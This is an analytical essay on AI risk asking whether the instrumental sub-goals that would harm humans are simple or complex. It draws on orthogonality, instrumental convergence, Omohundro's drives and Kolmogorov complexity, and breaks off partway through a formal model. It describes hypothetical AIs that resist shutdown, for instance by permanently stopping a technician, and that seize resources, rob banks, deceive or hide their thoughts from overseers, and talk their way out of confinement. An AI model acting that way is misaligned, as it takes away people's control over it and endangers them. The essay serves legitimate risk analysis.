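# Are the instrumental goals that would harm humans simple or complex, and what does the answer imply for the danger of unfriendly AI?

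## Background: how an AI could harm people without wanting to

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal, or sub-goal, is something it pursues because it helps to achieve a final goal. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on this distinction to explain how an AI could hurt people without wanting to, as a means to some other end. They disagree about what kind of sub-goals would lead to such harm. On one view, a few simple sub-goals, such as gathering resources, are enough, and these are useful for almost any objective. On the opposing view, large-scale harm requires complicated sub-goals specifically about human beings, so nobody should assume that an AI will have them by default.

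People with different goals often share sub-goals. Drivers have all sorts of destinations, but nearly all of them have to stop for fuel sometimes. This example comes from *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the AI-risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses the example of tax returns. Hardly anyone files one for its own sake, but not filing brings trouble that would get in the way of most other things people want. Someone who knows nothing about a stranger's ambitions can therefore predict fairly safely that the stranger will buy fuel and file taxes.

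A sub-goal can be useful to nearly everyone and still be complicated. Filling a tank is quick to describe, but filing a tax return would take a long time to explain to someone from a society without taxes, because it involves a tax authority, a body of law and filing deadlines.

### Unfriendly AI and the orthogonality thesis

"Unfriendly AI" is a technical term, and an unfriendly AI need not have hostile goals. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, defines the term in its reference entry *Unfriendly Artificial Intelligence* as a general AI that is capable of doing humanity great harm and has goals that make doing so useful. This definition assumes that harming people would be useful to the AI, which is a large part of what the two sides dispute. A wider definition, which leaves that question open, is a very capable AI whose goals do not include human welfare in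 the right way.

The usual explanation for why something very intelligent could have such goals is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named. It holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be, so a very clever agent could have nearly any goal, and so could a stupid one. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and an agent can use that skill to pursue any end. One can conceive of a brilliant AI that cares only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or about calculating further decimals of pi.

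In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the thesis but concedes that it is false if taken literally. An agent that wants above all to be less intelligent will not stay intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down cannot function. Armstrong therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are unmanageably complex, and argues for the thesis in all other cases by spelling out what denying it would imply. If no highly capable agent could have some goal G, then no efficient program for pursuing G could exist. A human society with a strong motive, vast resources and a million years would fail to design one, and no training or evolution would ever produce one. These consequences are very hard to believe for a goal like making paperclips.

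The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to how the orthogonality thesis is used. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a post introducing their paper, reconstructs the case for existential risk as two premises: that superintelligence is possible and would be out of human control, and that intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. They argue that "intelligence" changes its meaning between the two. A superintelligence is supposed to outdo humans in virtually every domain, including ethical reasoning, whereas the orthogonality thesis concerns only skill at reaching goals. The objection could be answered with a point from Bostrom's paper. Even if moral truths exist and move anyone who fully grasps them, an agent might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to grasp them. Such an agent might not count as superintelligent on a strict definition, but its skill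 at planning would still make it dangerous.

The thesis is about which agents are possible, not how likely they are. Armstrong concludes only that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals, so designers will have to work on the goals directly.

### The paperclip maximizer

The standard example is an AI that makes paperclips. In the published version, from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a well-meaning team mistakenly designs a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. It starts turning first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal because that would mean fewer paperclips.

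According to the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, Yudkowsky first mentioned the paperclip maximizer on a mailing list, and paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build such a machine and they carry no emotional charge. Many readers took the moral to be that people might give an AI the wrong instructions. Yudkowsky has since said the intended lesson was that people might aim for some other goal and the AI's internal processes might settle on one that looks arbitrary from the outside. Under either reading, the thought experiment combines the orthogonality thesis with instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals find the same sub-goals useful.

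The paperclip goal does not involve humans, but the same entry lists variants that do. An AI that aims to eliminate cancer could succeed by killing everyone who might get it, and one that aims to increase the number of smiles could rearrange people's faces. Unsurprisingly, pursuing those goals affects people, since the goals are about them. An AI that aims to make paperclips would affect humans only through the means it uses.

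### Indifference

The early literature on AI risk rejected the idea that dangerous machines would resent humans, as they tend to in popular stories. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) attributes the idea of a robot rebellion to science fiction, in which machines somehow develop a primate's resentment of low status. Bostrom points out that one might expect resentment, in-group loyalty and concern for reputation in a social species that evolved, but that an artificial mind need not have any of them. An AI would hate humans only if somebody or something gave it that rather specific final goal, but it would be indifferent to them if nobody succeeded in making it care.

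In a 2015 question-and-answer session, recorded in the Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, the physicist Stephen Hawking used a hydroelectric project to illustrate how an AI could harm people without wanting to. The person in charge of the project bears no ill will towards ants, but if there is an anthill in the valley to be flooded, the ants will drown.

Hawking's comparison with ants is a good one, but it also shows that indifference leaves much unexplained. People are indifferent to nearly all ants, and most anthills are fine. Hawking's ants die because they live in a valley and the reservoir has to fill all of it. An indifferent AI becomes dangerous when something it does for its own reasons interferes with something people need, and there are two rather different accounts of how that might happen.

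### Two stories of harm

In the first story, the AI takes resources. Humans need land, energy and materials to survive, and an AI may have other uses for them. Yudkowsky and colleagues imagine superintelligent AIs, with robots and data networks, that harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. If any other use of that energy would serve the AIs' goals better than keeping humans alive, humans would probably not survive.

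In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that a wholly indifferent AI would have reason to use the Earth's resources even though the rest of the universe holds far more. It could mine asteroids and also harvest the biosphere, as long as the biosphere holds more energy than collecting it takes. And if the AI enclosed the sun to capture its output, the Earth would freeze even if the AI had no use for anything on it.

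The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying under the same post, thought this was a weak account of the danger. Christiano guessed that killing humanity would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month, so even a slight preference for or against human survival would outweigh the gain from taking everything. Christiano still gave roughly even odds that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths, but mostly by other routes: AIs at war with one another that cannot risk going slowly, weaker AIs that carry out threats or kill people in the course of taking over, or AIs that have their own preferences about what to do with the Earth. Christiano made clear that these figures were guesses. Soares replied that the post was only about an AI that does not care at all, and that whether an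 AI would care slightly is a separate argument.

In the second story, the AI needs something that humans control, or needs them not to interfere, so it persuades, deceives, employs or confines them. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that even a superintelligence on an isolated computer, able to communicate only by text, might talk its keepers into letting it out. *If Anyone Builds It* describes an AI that hides what it is doing and hires people to do its early physical work without their knowing what the work is for.

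Cold Takes' *Why Would AI Aim to Defeat Humanity*, an essay by the AI-risk writer Holden Karnofsky, describes deception as systematically acting in ways that cause people to misunderstand what is happening in the world. Karnofsky suggests that an AI could learn this from its training, because human trainers are sometimes confused or misinformed and will then penalise it for accurate information and reward it for behaviour that merely makes things look good.

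The second story may only be true for a time. If Anyone Builds It's *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* argues that whatever an AI ends up wanting, living humans will seldom be the best way to get it. If so, an AI would have dealings with people while it depended on them, and after that the first story would apply.

An AI in the first story could do all its damage without any sub-goal about people. In the second, it has to keep track of what particular people believe and want, what they would notice, and what they could do about it. Some arguments fall between the two. Soares gives a further reason for an AI to get rid of humanity: people who have built one superintelligence could build a second, which might be a serious rival. Killing people for that reason is a sub-goal about people, but a fairly simple one.

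### The question

The question is whether a simple sub-goal is enough to make an AI harm people, or whether harm requires further, complicated sub-goals. A simple sub-goal is enough if an AI that pursues it competently, in the world as it is, will harm people without adopting any other sub-goal that concerns them. For now, "simple" means quick to state.

A 2016 exchange between Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan shows how easy it is to overlook this question. Yudkowsky set out the case for worry in four steps and asked Caplan which of them he denied. The second step, instrumental convergence, begins with a paperclip maximizer that has a use for the atoms in human bodies. It then moves, with the word "similarly", to an AI that persuades its programmers it is friendly, conceals its thoughts from them and gives no sign of trouble until it is nearly sure of winning. This puts the first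 and second stories under one heading. They may belong together, but the second requires much more of the AI than the first.

Caplan accepted instrumental convergence but objected to other parts of the argument, mainly the idea that an AI's abilities might grow very fast. Caplan also thought "not automatically nice" was a weak reason to worry, since no species is automatically nice. In Caplan's view, the argument needed a stronger premise, that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. One reader objected that instrumental convergence, which Caplan had just accepted, seems to imply that people could easily make dangerous AIs by accident. That implication depends on how complex an AI's sub-goals must be before pursuing them harms people.

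If the simple sub-goals are enough to cause harm, any sufficiently capable AI whose goals leave people out could harm them. It would then make sense to say, as the Alignment Forum does, that almost any powerful AI is lethal unless someone has explicitly built it to be benevolent. *What power seeking theorems do not show*, a critical study by the philosopher David Thorstad, summarises this reasoning as an argument from power-seeking. According to the argument, agents with a wide variety of goals will be motivated to seek power, and in seeking it they will disempower humanity, which means permanently taking away its control over its own future.

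The argument that an AI could harm people without wanting to is incomplete if the harm requires complicated sub-goals. A contributor to *No Basic AI Drives*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, granted that destroying things is easier than creating them, but argued that an AI that destroys human values by improving itself without limit is among the most complex existential risks. On that view, a catastrophe is one specific outcome among many, and anyone who predicts it needs some evidence that AIs will form the sub-goals it requires.

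Readers of this literature often confuse two claims that use the word "simple". The first is that simple final goals are dangerous. *A Primer On Risks From AI* predicts that an AI's goals will be "simple and their realization remorseless", and Bostrom thinks it would probably be easier to build an AI that values only the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare. The reasoning is that human values are extremely complicated, as Yudkowsky and colleagues stress, so a simple goal will almost certainly leave most of them out.

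The other claim, that harmful sub-goals are simple, concerns what an AI does to reach its final goal, whatever that goal is. Either claim can be true without the other. *If Anyone Builds It* describes an AI with a very complex final goal, one that cares about as many as ten million strange things, and predicts that it would still take the resources people live on. Conversely, an AI that wants only paperclips might start out as a program on a company's server, able to get more steel only by winning over managers, suppliers and regulators. Its final goal would be simple, but its sub-goals would be very complex. Whether AIs are likely to have simple final goals is an empirical question, and answering it would not show whether the sub-goals that do harm are simple or complex.

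## What makes a goal, a sub-goal or a plan complex

Suppose a company puts an AI in charge of a factory and tells it to make as many paperclips as possible in a year. At least four things about this AI could be complex: its final goal, its sub-goals, its plan, and the computation needed to find that plan. The final goal fits in one sentence. A sub-goal might be just as short, like getting more electricity, or much more involved, like winning over the officials who allocate it. The plan is everything the AI does during the year, down to each email and machine setting. Finding the plan could take a huge amount of computation, even if the plan is easy to describe afterwards.

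"Harmful sub-goals are complex" could mean that they take a long time to describe or that they are hard to work out. A faster computer makes a plan easier to work out but doesn't shorten its description. The objection that nobody should expect complicated sub-goals by default is mostly about length of description, since its premise is that anything with a long description is unlikely to turn up unless somebody puts it there.

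### Description length

The usual measure of complexity is description length, or Kolmogorov complexity. If a goal, sub-goal or plan is written as a string of bits, x, then K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that prints x and stops. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of ten thousand 1s in a row, which a one-line loop can print. A short program can also print any number of digits of pi, even though they look random. But a record of ten thousand coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

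In everyday speech, a complex thing is one with many interacting parts, which differs from the technical sense. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference in *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008) with a program that simulates evolution, runs a contest among 10^44 artificial organisms and prints the winner. The winner may be as intricate as any animal, but it is no more complex in the technical sense than the program, because the program is one description of the winner. Yudkowsky also suggests that describing the entire universe might take only about 500 bits, enough to write down the laws of physics. Describing the Earth alone would take far more, because the description also has to specify where in the universe to look.

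No program can compute K for every string, and it is generally easier to show that something is simple than that it is complex. A short description is enough to show simplicity. Showing complexity means ruling out every shorter description, which is possible only up to a limit. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, proves a version of Gregory Chaitin's theorem that for any formal theory whose theorems are all true, there is a number of bits such that the theory cannot prove, of any particular string, that its complexity exceeds that number. Shen roughly estimates that the number is at most 100,000 for most natural choices of theory and language. A person who calls an elaborate scheme enormously complex is usually reporting only that nobody has found a short description of it.

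### The simplicity prior

Description length matters for prediction because of the simplicity prior, a mathematical form of Occam's razor that gives each possibility a weight of about 2 to the power of −K, where K is its description length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a possibility that takes ten more bits to describe than its rival starts out 1,024 times less likely. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) explains Ray Solomonoff's version, which adds up the weights of all the programs that produce a given string. The shortest programs contribute most of the sum, so the result is much the same.

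There would be very little to worry about if harmful sub-goals took thousands more bits to describe than harmless ones and the simplicity prior were the right way to guess an AI's sub-goals, but both conditions are doubtful. The prior is meant for possibilities about which nothing else is known, whereas an AI's sub-goals depend on its final goal and its beliefs. Applying the prior to final goals instead, or weighting whole plans by their length, could also give quite different results.

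### How much depends on the language

K depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a constant. Grünwald and Vitányi explain why, using LISP and Java. You can turn any Java program for x into a LISP program by adding a translator from Java to LISP in front. The shortest LISP program for x is therefore longer than the shortest Java program by at most the length of the translator, which is the same for every x. The same argument works in the other direction.

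The constant hardly matters for very long strings, but it could matter more than anything else for a sub-goal that takes a few hundred bits. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that the constant can be arbitrarily large, and that one could rig a language so that a favoured hypothesis has the code "0" while all its rivals are extremely long. One could also invent a language with a one-symbol word for "win the officials' trust and obtain the grid contract". Grünwald and Vitányi therefore warn that a bare statement of one particular string's complexity is "not very meaningful".

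The choice of language can also affect how an agent behaves. AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, relies on a simplicity prior. Leike and Hutter (2015) found in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an unlucky or malicious choice of language can make AIXI misbehave drastically, and no theorem limits the damage to a constant.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) recommends putting prior knowledge, in the extreme case all of science, in front of the string in question. This makes the whole string long, so predictions about how it continues depend much less on the choice of language. An AI that makes plans in the real world has plenty of background knowledge, which is a good reason to measure the complexity of its sub-goals relative to what it already knows.

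### Conditional complexity

The conditional complexity K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. Shen gives the example of sending a text to a friend who already has a similar one. You can save a lot of space by sending only what is needed to turn the friend's text into yours.

Some familiar claims about complexity hold only under certain conditions. In *Complexity of value*, for example, Yudkowsky claims that human values are extremely complicated for an AI that must be complete when built and cannot observe humans afterward. If an AI already had a detailed model of people, a description of what they value could refer to parts of that model and might be far shorter. Somebody would still have to make the AI care about what the description refers to.

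Sub-goals benefit even more from background knowledge. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), Yudkowsky describes someone who wants chocolate, so wants to drive to the supermarket, so wants the car keys. When the person hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket, they put the keys down and order a chocolate pizza. One new fact has replaced the whole chain of sub-goals without changing the wish for chocolate.

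The essay then describes a simple decision system with four parts: the possible outcomes, the possible actions, a function that scores each outcome, and a function that gives the probability of each outcome for each action. The system picks the action with the highest expected score. It has no separate list of sub-goals. Once the system's model includes how events cause other events, sub-goals appear as states that tend to lead to good outcomes, and looking for them saves computation. Their content comes from this causal model.

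### Why a sub-goal needs no specification of its own

Let g be the AI's final goal, w its model of the world and s one of its sub-goals. Let P be a planner, meaning a program that takes g and w and prints s. To describe s to someone who already has g and w, it is enough to send them P with a short instruction to run it on the two things they have. Since this is one way to describe s, the shortest way cannot be longer:

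K(s | g, w) ≤ K(P) + c

Here c is the length of the instruction, which does not depend on the goal, the world model or the sub-goal. The inequality is a special case of what Hutter calls information non-increase, the principle that applying a computable function to an object increases the object's complexity by at most the length of the function. Someone who has neither g nor w also needs descriptions of both, so K(s) is at most K(g) + K(w) + K(P) plus a constant.

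Even if s runs to a thousand pages about the fears and ambitions of particular officials, its conditional complexity is no more than the length of the planner plus c. If the final goal is simple and the planner is short, nearly all the detail in those pages must come from the world model.

The objection from complexity is therefore mistaken if it assumes that somebody would have to put the complicated sub-goal into the AI. A programmer who specifies the paperclip goal does not also have to specify an interest in local politics. If the AI knows enough about the town and can plan, it will develop that interest when it is useful, much as the chocolate lover develops an interest in pizza delivery. An objector could still doubt that the AI would know enough, or that its planner would choose that sub-goal, but counting bits would not settle either doubt.

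The inequality is true of every planner, including useless ones. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an "indifferent" planner, which produces the same behaviour whatever goal it receives. A planner that ignores its inputs and always prints a plot against the mayor has to contain the plot, so K(P) is about as large as K(s) and the inequality is uninformative. It is informative only if P is much shorter than s, and it is most informative about an AI whose planner is general, so that the same program would find good sub-goals for making paperclips, growing wheat or curing a disease.

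The inequality also covers only the sub-goal that the planner prints. Many other sub-goals might serve g nearly as well, and some of them will have no short description even given g and w. If the planner chooses randomly among about a million equally good options, the result can take another 20 bits to specify, since 2^20 is roughly a million.

The inequality also doesn't show that s is harmful. It would hold if the planner printed "Ask the town council for more electricity and accept its answer" or a sub-goal of moving the factory somewhere else. To show that an AI would harm people, one has to show that a competent planner would choose harmful sub-goals given the goals and the world in question.

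### Electricity for paperclips

For example, suppose electricity limits the paperclip factory's output, and the AI has two ways to get more. It could take the town's electricity by diverting the supply at the substation, or it could win the officials' trust and obtain the grid contract, which would give the factory first claim on the same supply. The numbers below are invented because nobody can compute the real ones. The sub-goals are described in enough detail to act on.

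| Item | Illustrative length in bits |
|---|---|
| Final goal g: as many paperclips as possible in a year | 1,000 |
| World model w, including the town, its grid and its officials | 10,000,000 |
| General planner P | 2,000 |
| "Take the town's electricity", measured alone | 5,000 |
| "Win the officials' trust and obtain the grid contract", measured alone | 80,000 |
| Either sub-goal given g and w, if P chooses it | at most 2,100 |

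Taking the electricity is much simpler than applying for a contract when each sub-goal is measured alone. A description of taking the electricity has to specify what electricity is, where the substation is and which switches to operate. A description of applying for a contract has to cover several officials, what each of them wants and believes, what a contract is, and how a council awards one. Someone who applied the simplicity prior directly to these descriptions would conclude that the AI is 2^75,000 times more likely to take the electricity than to apply for a contract.

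Given g and w, describing either sub-goal takes at most 2,100 bits if the planner chooses it, because the planner takes 2,000 bits and the instruction to run it takes, say, 100. If the planner is also given, the instruction is enough. All the facts about officials are in the world model, which the AI needs anyway to run a factory in that town.

The planner's choice of sub-goal depends on the facts. If the substation has no guard and nobody would notice for a year, diverting the supply may produce the most paperclips. If the grid operator can disconnect the factory within minutes, courting the officials will probably do better. A few entries in w make the difference, and they have little to do with which sub-goal is longer. In English, "take the town's electricity" has four words and the alternative has nine. At 16 bits a word, which is enough for a vocabulary of about 65,000, the difference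 is 80 bits, so a simplicity prior over the phrases would make the raid about a trillion trillion times more likely. Such a prior would predict the behavior of ordinary businesses very badly, because they nearly always get their electricity by contract.

The short phrases are also misleading because they leave out conditions. Yudkowsky notes in *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* that a sub-goal comes with a condition attached. A paperclip maximizer's sub-goal is to get matter in a way that still lets it make paperclips, and the factory AI's is to get the electricity without burning out a transformer. Spelling out every such condition would make a sub-goal very long if measured alone, but given g and w, they all reduce to "in whatever way leads to the most paperclips".

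The length of a sub-goal is also a poor guide to the harm it does. If the contract lets the factory run day and night while the hospital goes without power, the people in the hospital suffer the same harm whether the AI's sub-goal takes 80,000 bits to write down or far fewer.

### Whole plans and the work of finding them

A plan contains all its sub-goals and actions, but it can be less complex than the sum of them, because an action that looks arbitrary by itself may complete a pattern. *Computing Complexity-aware Plans Using Kolmogorov Complexity* (Stefansson and Johansson, 2021) measures a plan's complexity by the description length of its sequence of actions, and proves that this length cannot be split into one term for the present action and another for the rest. The paper also observes that the best plans tend to have regularities, because all their actions lead towards the same goal.

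A very long plan can have a short description. Bäckström and Jonsson (2014), in *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations*, use the example of a binary counter, which is a row of switches with one action for each switch. The action turns its switch on and all the lower ones off, and is available only when that switch is off and all the lower ones are on. If every switch starts off, it takes 16 actions to turn on the last of 5 switches and more than a trillion to turn on the last of 41, but "count upwards until the last switch is on" describes the whole plan in both cases.

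Bäckström and Jonsson prove that no compression method can give a short description to every optimal plan for every problem. They also show that it is probably impossible in general to give even one plan per problem a short description from which the user can read off the actions efficiently. This is compatible with the inequality for sub-goals. "Whatever plan P finds for this problem" is a short description of one plan, but anyone who has only that description must run P to learn what to do first.

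P may be impossible to run in practice. The 2,000-bit planner in the example is short because its method is crude. It tries every possible plan, uses the world model to predict how many paperclips each would yield, and keeps the best. If the AI chooses among 1,000 actions each day, there are 10^1,095 possible plans for the year, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. K doesn't account for running time, because its definition puts no limit on how long a program may run.

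The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that also counts running time, by adding its logarithm to the length of the program. Trying 10^1,095 plans adds about 3,600 bits, plus a little for evaluating each plan. By Levin's measure, the scheme to win over the officials therefore takes under 6,000 bits given g and w, still far less than 80,000. But because the measure uses a logarithm, it adds only those 3,600 bits for a computation that nobody will ever carry out. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, takes a stricter approach in *The First Law of Complexodynamics* and counts only programs that finish quickly. A program of about log(t) bits can give the state of a simple deterministic system after t steps, but it typically needs at least on the order of t steps to do so, and a tight enough time limit rules it out.

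Real planners take shortcuts. Yudkowsky points out that an AI laying rails for a cart of titanium can mostly ignore what the titanium is for. But useful shortcuts add to the planner's own complexity, K(P), which makes the inequality less informative. If the planner is a neural network with billions of parameters, its size alone gives a limit of billions of bits, which is too high to rule out even elaborate schemes against officials.

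One can often get a much lower figure by describing how the network was produced. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) discuss AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level without studying human games. The rules of the games and the learning algorithm are both short, and running them again would in principle reproduce the network, so the standard theory assigns the network very little information. Finzi and colleagues think this misses something important, because an observer with limited computing power cannot work out the strategies just by reading the rules and has to learn them.

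They make the same point with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. With unlimited computing power, an observer could predict everything in the game by applying the rules. Without it, the observer does better to learn about the patterns that emerge, such as the "gliders" that travel across the grid. Similarly, the AI at the paperclip factory cannot simulate the town atom by atom, so before it can make any plan that involves the officials, it has to learn what officials are, what they can do and how people come to trust one another.

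## The argument that harm follows from a few simple sub-goals

The AI at the paperclip factory must learn a lot about officials to win them over, but it can discover that it needs more electricity without knowing anything about people. The argument that simple sub-goals like getting more electricity are enough to cause harm usually starts from *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro.

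### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro defines a drive as a tendency that an AI will have unless something explicitly counteracts it, and argues that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design will have the same few drives. His main example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk about the paper, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

One drive is self-improvement. If the robot makes its search algorithm more efficient, it does the work once and plays better in every later game. But a botched change that altered its goal would also affect every later game, so the robot has reason to study its own design and write down its goals explicitly before changing anything. Omohundro doubts that designers could prevent self-improvement by denying the robot access to its own code. A clever enough system would look for a way around the restriction, such as building a second program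 to run the improved calculations.

Another drive is to be rational in the economist's sense. Suppose an agent would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. It will waste fuel driving in circles, and anyone who notices can charge it for each leg of the trip. According to a standard theorem in economics, others can exploit an agent in this way unless it acts as though it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Omohundro expects that AIs able to redesign themselves will fix such inconsistencies before anyone exploits them.

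An agent like this has reason to protect its utility function. If an arsonist persuaded a book-loving agent to adopt the goal of burning books, the agent would spend the rest of its existence working against what it now wants. Omohundro allows a few exceptions. For example, an agent might give itself a visible taste for revenge to deter others from harming it. The agent also has a related drive to avoid fooling itself. A robot that wants to win games gains nothing by editing its internal win counter and should keep it accurate, whereas a robot that only wants the highest number in the counter could edit it.

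The last two drives matter most for the danger to humans. A chess-playing robot can't play chess if someone switches it off, so it has reason to stay on. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reports that a nine-year-old nephew easily follows this argument and explains it to friends. The robot also has reason to acquire space, time, matter and usable energy, because having more of them helps with almost any goal.

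### Bostrom's version

Bostrom turned these drives into the instrumental convergence thesis, according to which many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain sub-goals because they are useful for many final goals and in many situations. He lists five such sub-goals and gives exceptions to each.

| Sub-goal | Why it helps with most final goals | When an agent might not bother |
|---|---|---|
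| Preserving itself | An agent that still exists later can do more for its goal | Exact copies will carry on the work |
| Keeping its final goals | A future self with other goals would not pursue the present ones | Others will make deals with it only if it visibly changes its goals |
| Becoming more intelligent | It will make better decisions | It can get reliable advice, or the improvement costs too much |
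| Improving its technology | It can get more of what it wants from the same inputs | Developing the technology costs more than it is worth |
| Acquiring resources | With good technology, it can turn matter and energy into almost anything | Its technology is poor, or rivals already hold the resources |

These sub-goals have exceptions. A sea squirt larva swims around until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain, which it no longer needs as much. Bostrom also disagrees with Omohundro about rationality. An agent that never expects anyone to exploit its slightly inconsistent beliefs through bets loses little by keeping them, and fixing them takes effort.

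An AI has the strongest reason to acquire resources when it has mature technology and no serious rivals. Such an AI could build a single self-replicating spacecraft and let its descendants collect resources from a large part of the observable universe. Even modest goals might justify this. An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then use further resources to check the count again and again. Each check is less useful than the one before, but if getting more resources takes the AI no effort and it has no better use for them, it has no reason to stop.

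This example depends on the AI maximising the probability of success and having no preference for using fewer resources. If it stopped at 99.9% confidence, or preferred to use less electricity, it might make 32 paperclips and switch itself off. A short goal can lead to unlimited acquisition, depending on how the agent pursues it.

### From useful sub-goals to harm

So far nothing on either list mentions hurting anyone. To get from there to harm, the argument needs several premises:

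1. The AI chooses its actions for their expected effect on its final goals.
2. More resources, or staying switched on, would help it reach those goals.
3. The AI is capable enough to notice this and act on it.
4. The best ways of getting the resources or staying on would deprive people of something they need.
5. Nothing else the AI wants gives it enough reason to avoid the harm.
6. People cannot stop the AI or make the harm too costly for it.

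In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro goes through these steps with the chess robot. If the robot expects a technician to keep trying to unplug it, it has reason to stop the technician permanently, and its utility function, which counts won games, assigns no negative value to murder. Money would let the robot buy chess books and hire chess tutors, so it also has a motive to rob banks.

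The sub-goals here are simple, but some of the methods are not. A bank robbery, for example, involves guards, alarms and an escape. Omohundro expects an AI to get other people's resources by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". Trade and murder would both serve the sub-goal of getting more resources, but trade may leave everyone better off. As with the factory's electricity, the sub-goal alone doesn't determine which method the robot will use.

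In Bostrom's argument, whether an AI's sub-goals lead to harm also depends on its circumstances. An AI whose goal is to calculate the decimals of pi might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation yields the most decimals. If it comes to expect more decimals from destroying humanity, it will change its behaviour at once. This is a good reason not to rely on an AI's cooperation when it cooperates only because doing so currently serves its goal. But it doesn't show how often an AI would be in a position where destroying humanity serves its goal better.

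The premise that nothing else restrains the AI also needs support. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) finds a gap in the argument for self-preservation. Even if staying on would help with one of an agent's goals, it doesn't follow that it would help with all of them taken together, because they might include respecting what people want. The inference is weaker still if staying on would lead to a catastrophe, since that would itself defeat many goals. Omohundro's chess robot avoids the problem because Omohundro gave it only one goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) similarly objects that Bostrom's thesis moves from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent will pursue.

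### "Most compactly describable goals"

Yudkowsky defines convergence more carefully in a reference entry from about 2016. The definition starts with some simple way of dividing all possible strategies into two groups, such as those that involve getting more resources and those that don't. Getting more resources is convergent if, for most "compactly describable goals", the best strategy is likely to be in the first group. As a rough standard, Yudkowsky suggests that this should look true of at least 90% of utility functions.

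The claim is limited to "compactly describable" goals because "most goals" has no clear meaning otherwise. There are infinitely many possible goals, including, for every plan, the goal of carrying out exactly that plan. Suppose an AI will face a million yes-or-no choices, and the first is whether to gather resources. Of all the goals of the form "make exactly this series of choices", half require a no to the first choice. If these goals counted equally with all the others, they could far outnumber goals like making paperclips, and resource-gathering would no longer be convergent.

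But nearly all of these goals take about a million bits to write down, while the paperclip goal in the earlier example took 1,000. If "compactly describable" means under, say, 10,000 bits, that definition excludes almost all the made-to-order goals but includes the paperclip goal.

A simplicity prior would not fully eliminate the made-to-order goals. It would give each one a minuscule weight, but there are 2^1,000,000 of them, and their combined weight would be about as large as that of the short template "make exactly this series of choices". How much that matters depends on how long the template is compared with "make paperclips", which depends on the language in which goals are written. Yudkowsky mentions this dependence in passing when he notes that the claim that most utility functions favour using more resources assumes some "computationally simple language" for writing them down.

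The qualifier also affects how many goals protect people, since simple goals tend to leave out most human values. That makes it easier to assume that nothing else the AI wants will restrain it. But nobody produces an AI by picking a simple goal at random, and the AI in *If Anyone Builds It* would have millions of strange preferences, not a simple goal. For that AI, the book argues instead that many of its preferences would be open-ended, so more resources would always help with some of them. This is plausible, but a goal with millions of parts also has more chances to include one that protects people, even if only by accident.

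Yudkowsky's definition also requires the strategies to fall into simple groups. "Acquire resources" is a better candidate for convergence than "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes", because a capable AI will probably find something better than a pickaxe. To call a strategy convergent, one has to believe that no strategy outside the group would do better, not just that the strategy is better than doing nothing. A $20,000 plane ticket would get you to San Francisco, but nobody should predict that you will buy it if someone else sells the same trip for $400.

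This limits what one can predict from convergence. Someone playing a much stronger chess program can be confident of losing without knowing the program's next move. Similarly, one might predict that an AI will acquire many resources without knowing how it will get them. But most of the harm depends on how it gets them. To predict harm from the broad sub-goal, one has to show that nearly all the effective ways of reaching it are harmful, or that the most effective ones are.

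### A model with regions and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, try to show this with a mathematical model. They argue against the suggestion that an AI with no interest in humans would leave them alone.

The universe consists of n separate regions, each in one of a finite number of states. At every time step, the agent chooses one action for each region, and the region's state changes according to a fixed rule. The agent also has a pool of resources and divides some of them among the regions. The actions available in a region depend on the resources it receives. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones, which the agent can then use in any region. Resources need not be physical. For example, a technology can count as a resource if it makes new actions available.

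A feasible strategy is a sequence of actions and allocations that never uses resources the agent lacks. The agent scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores:

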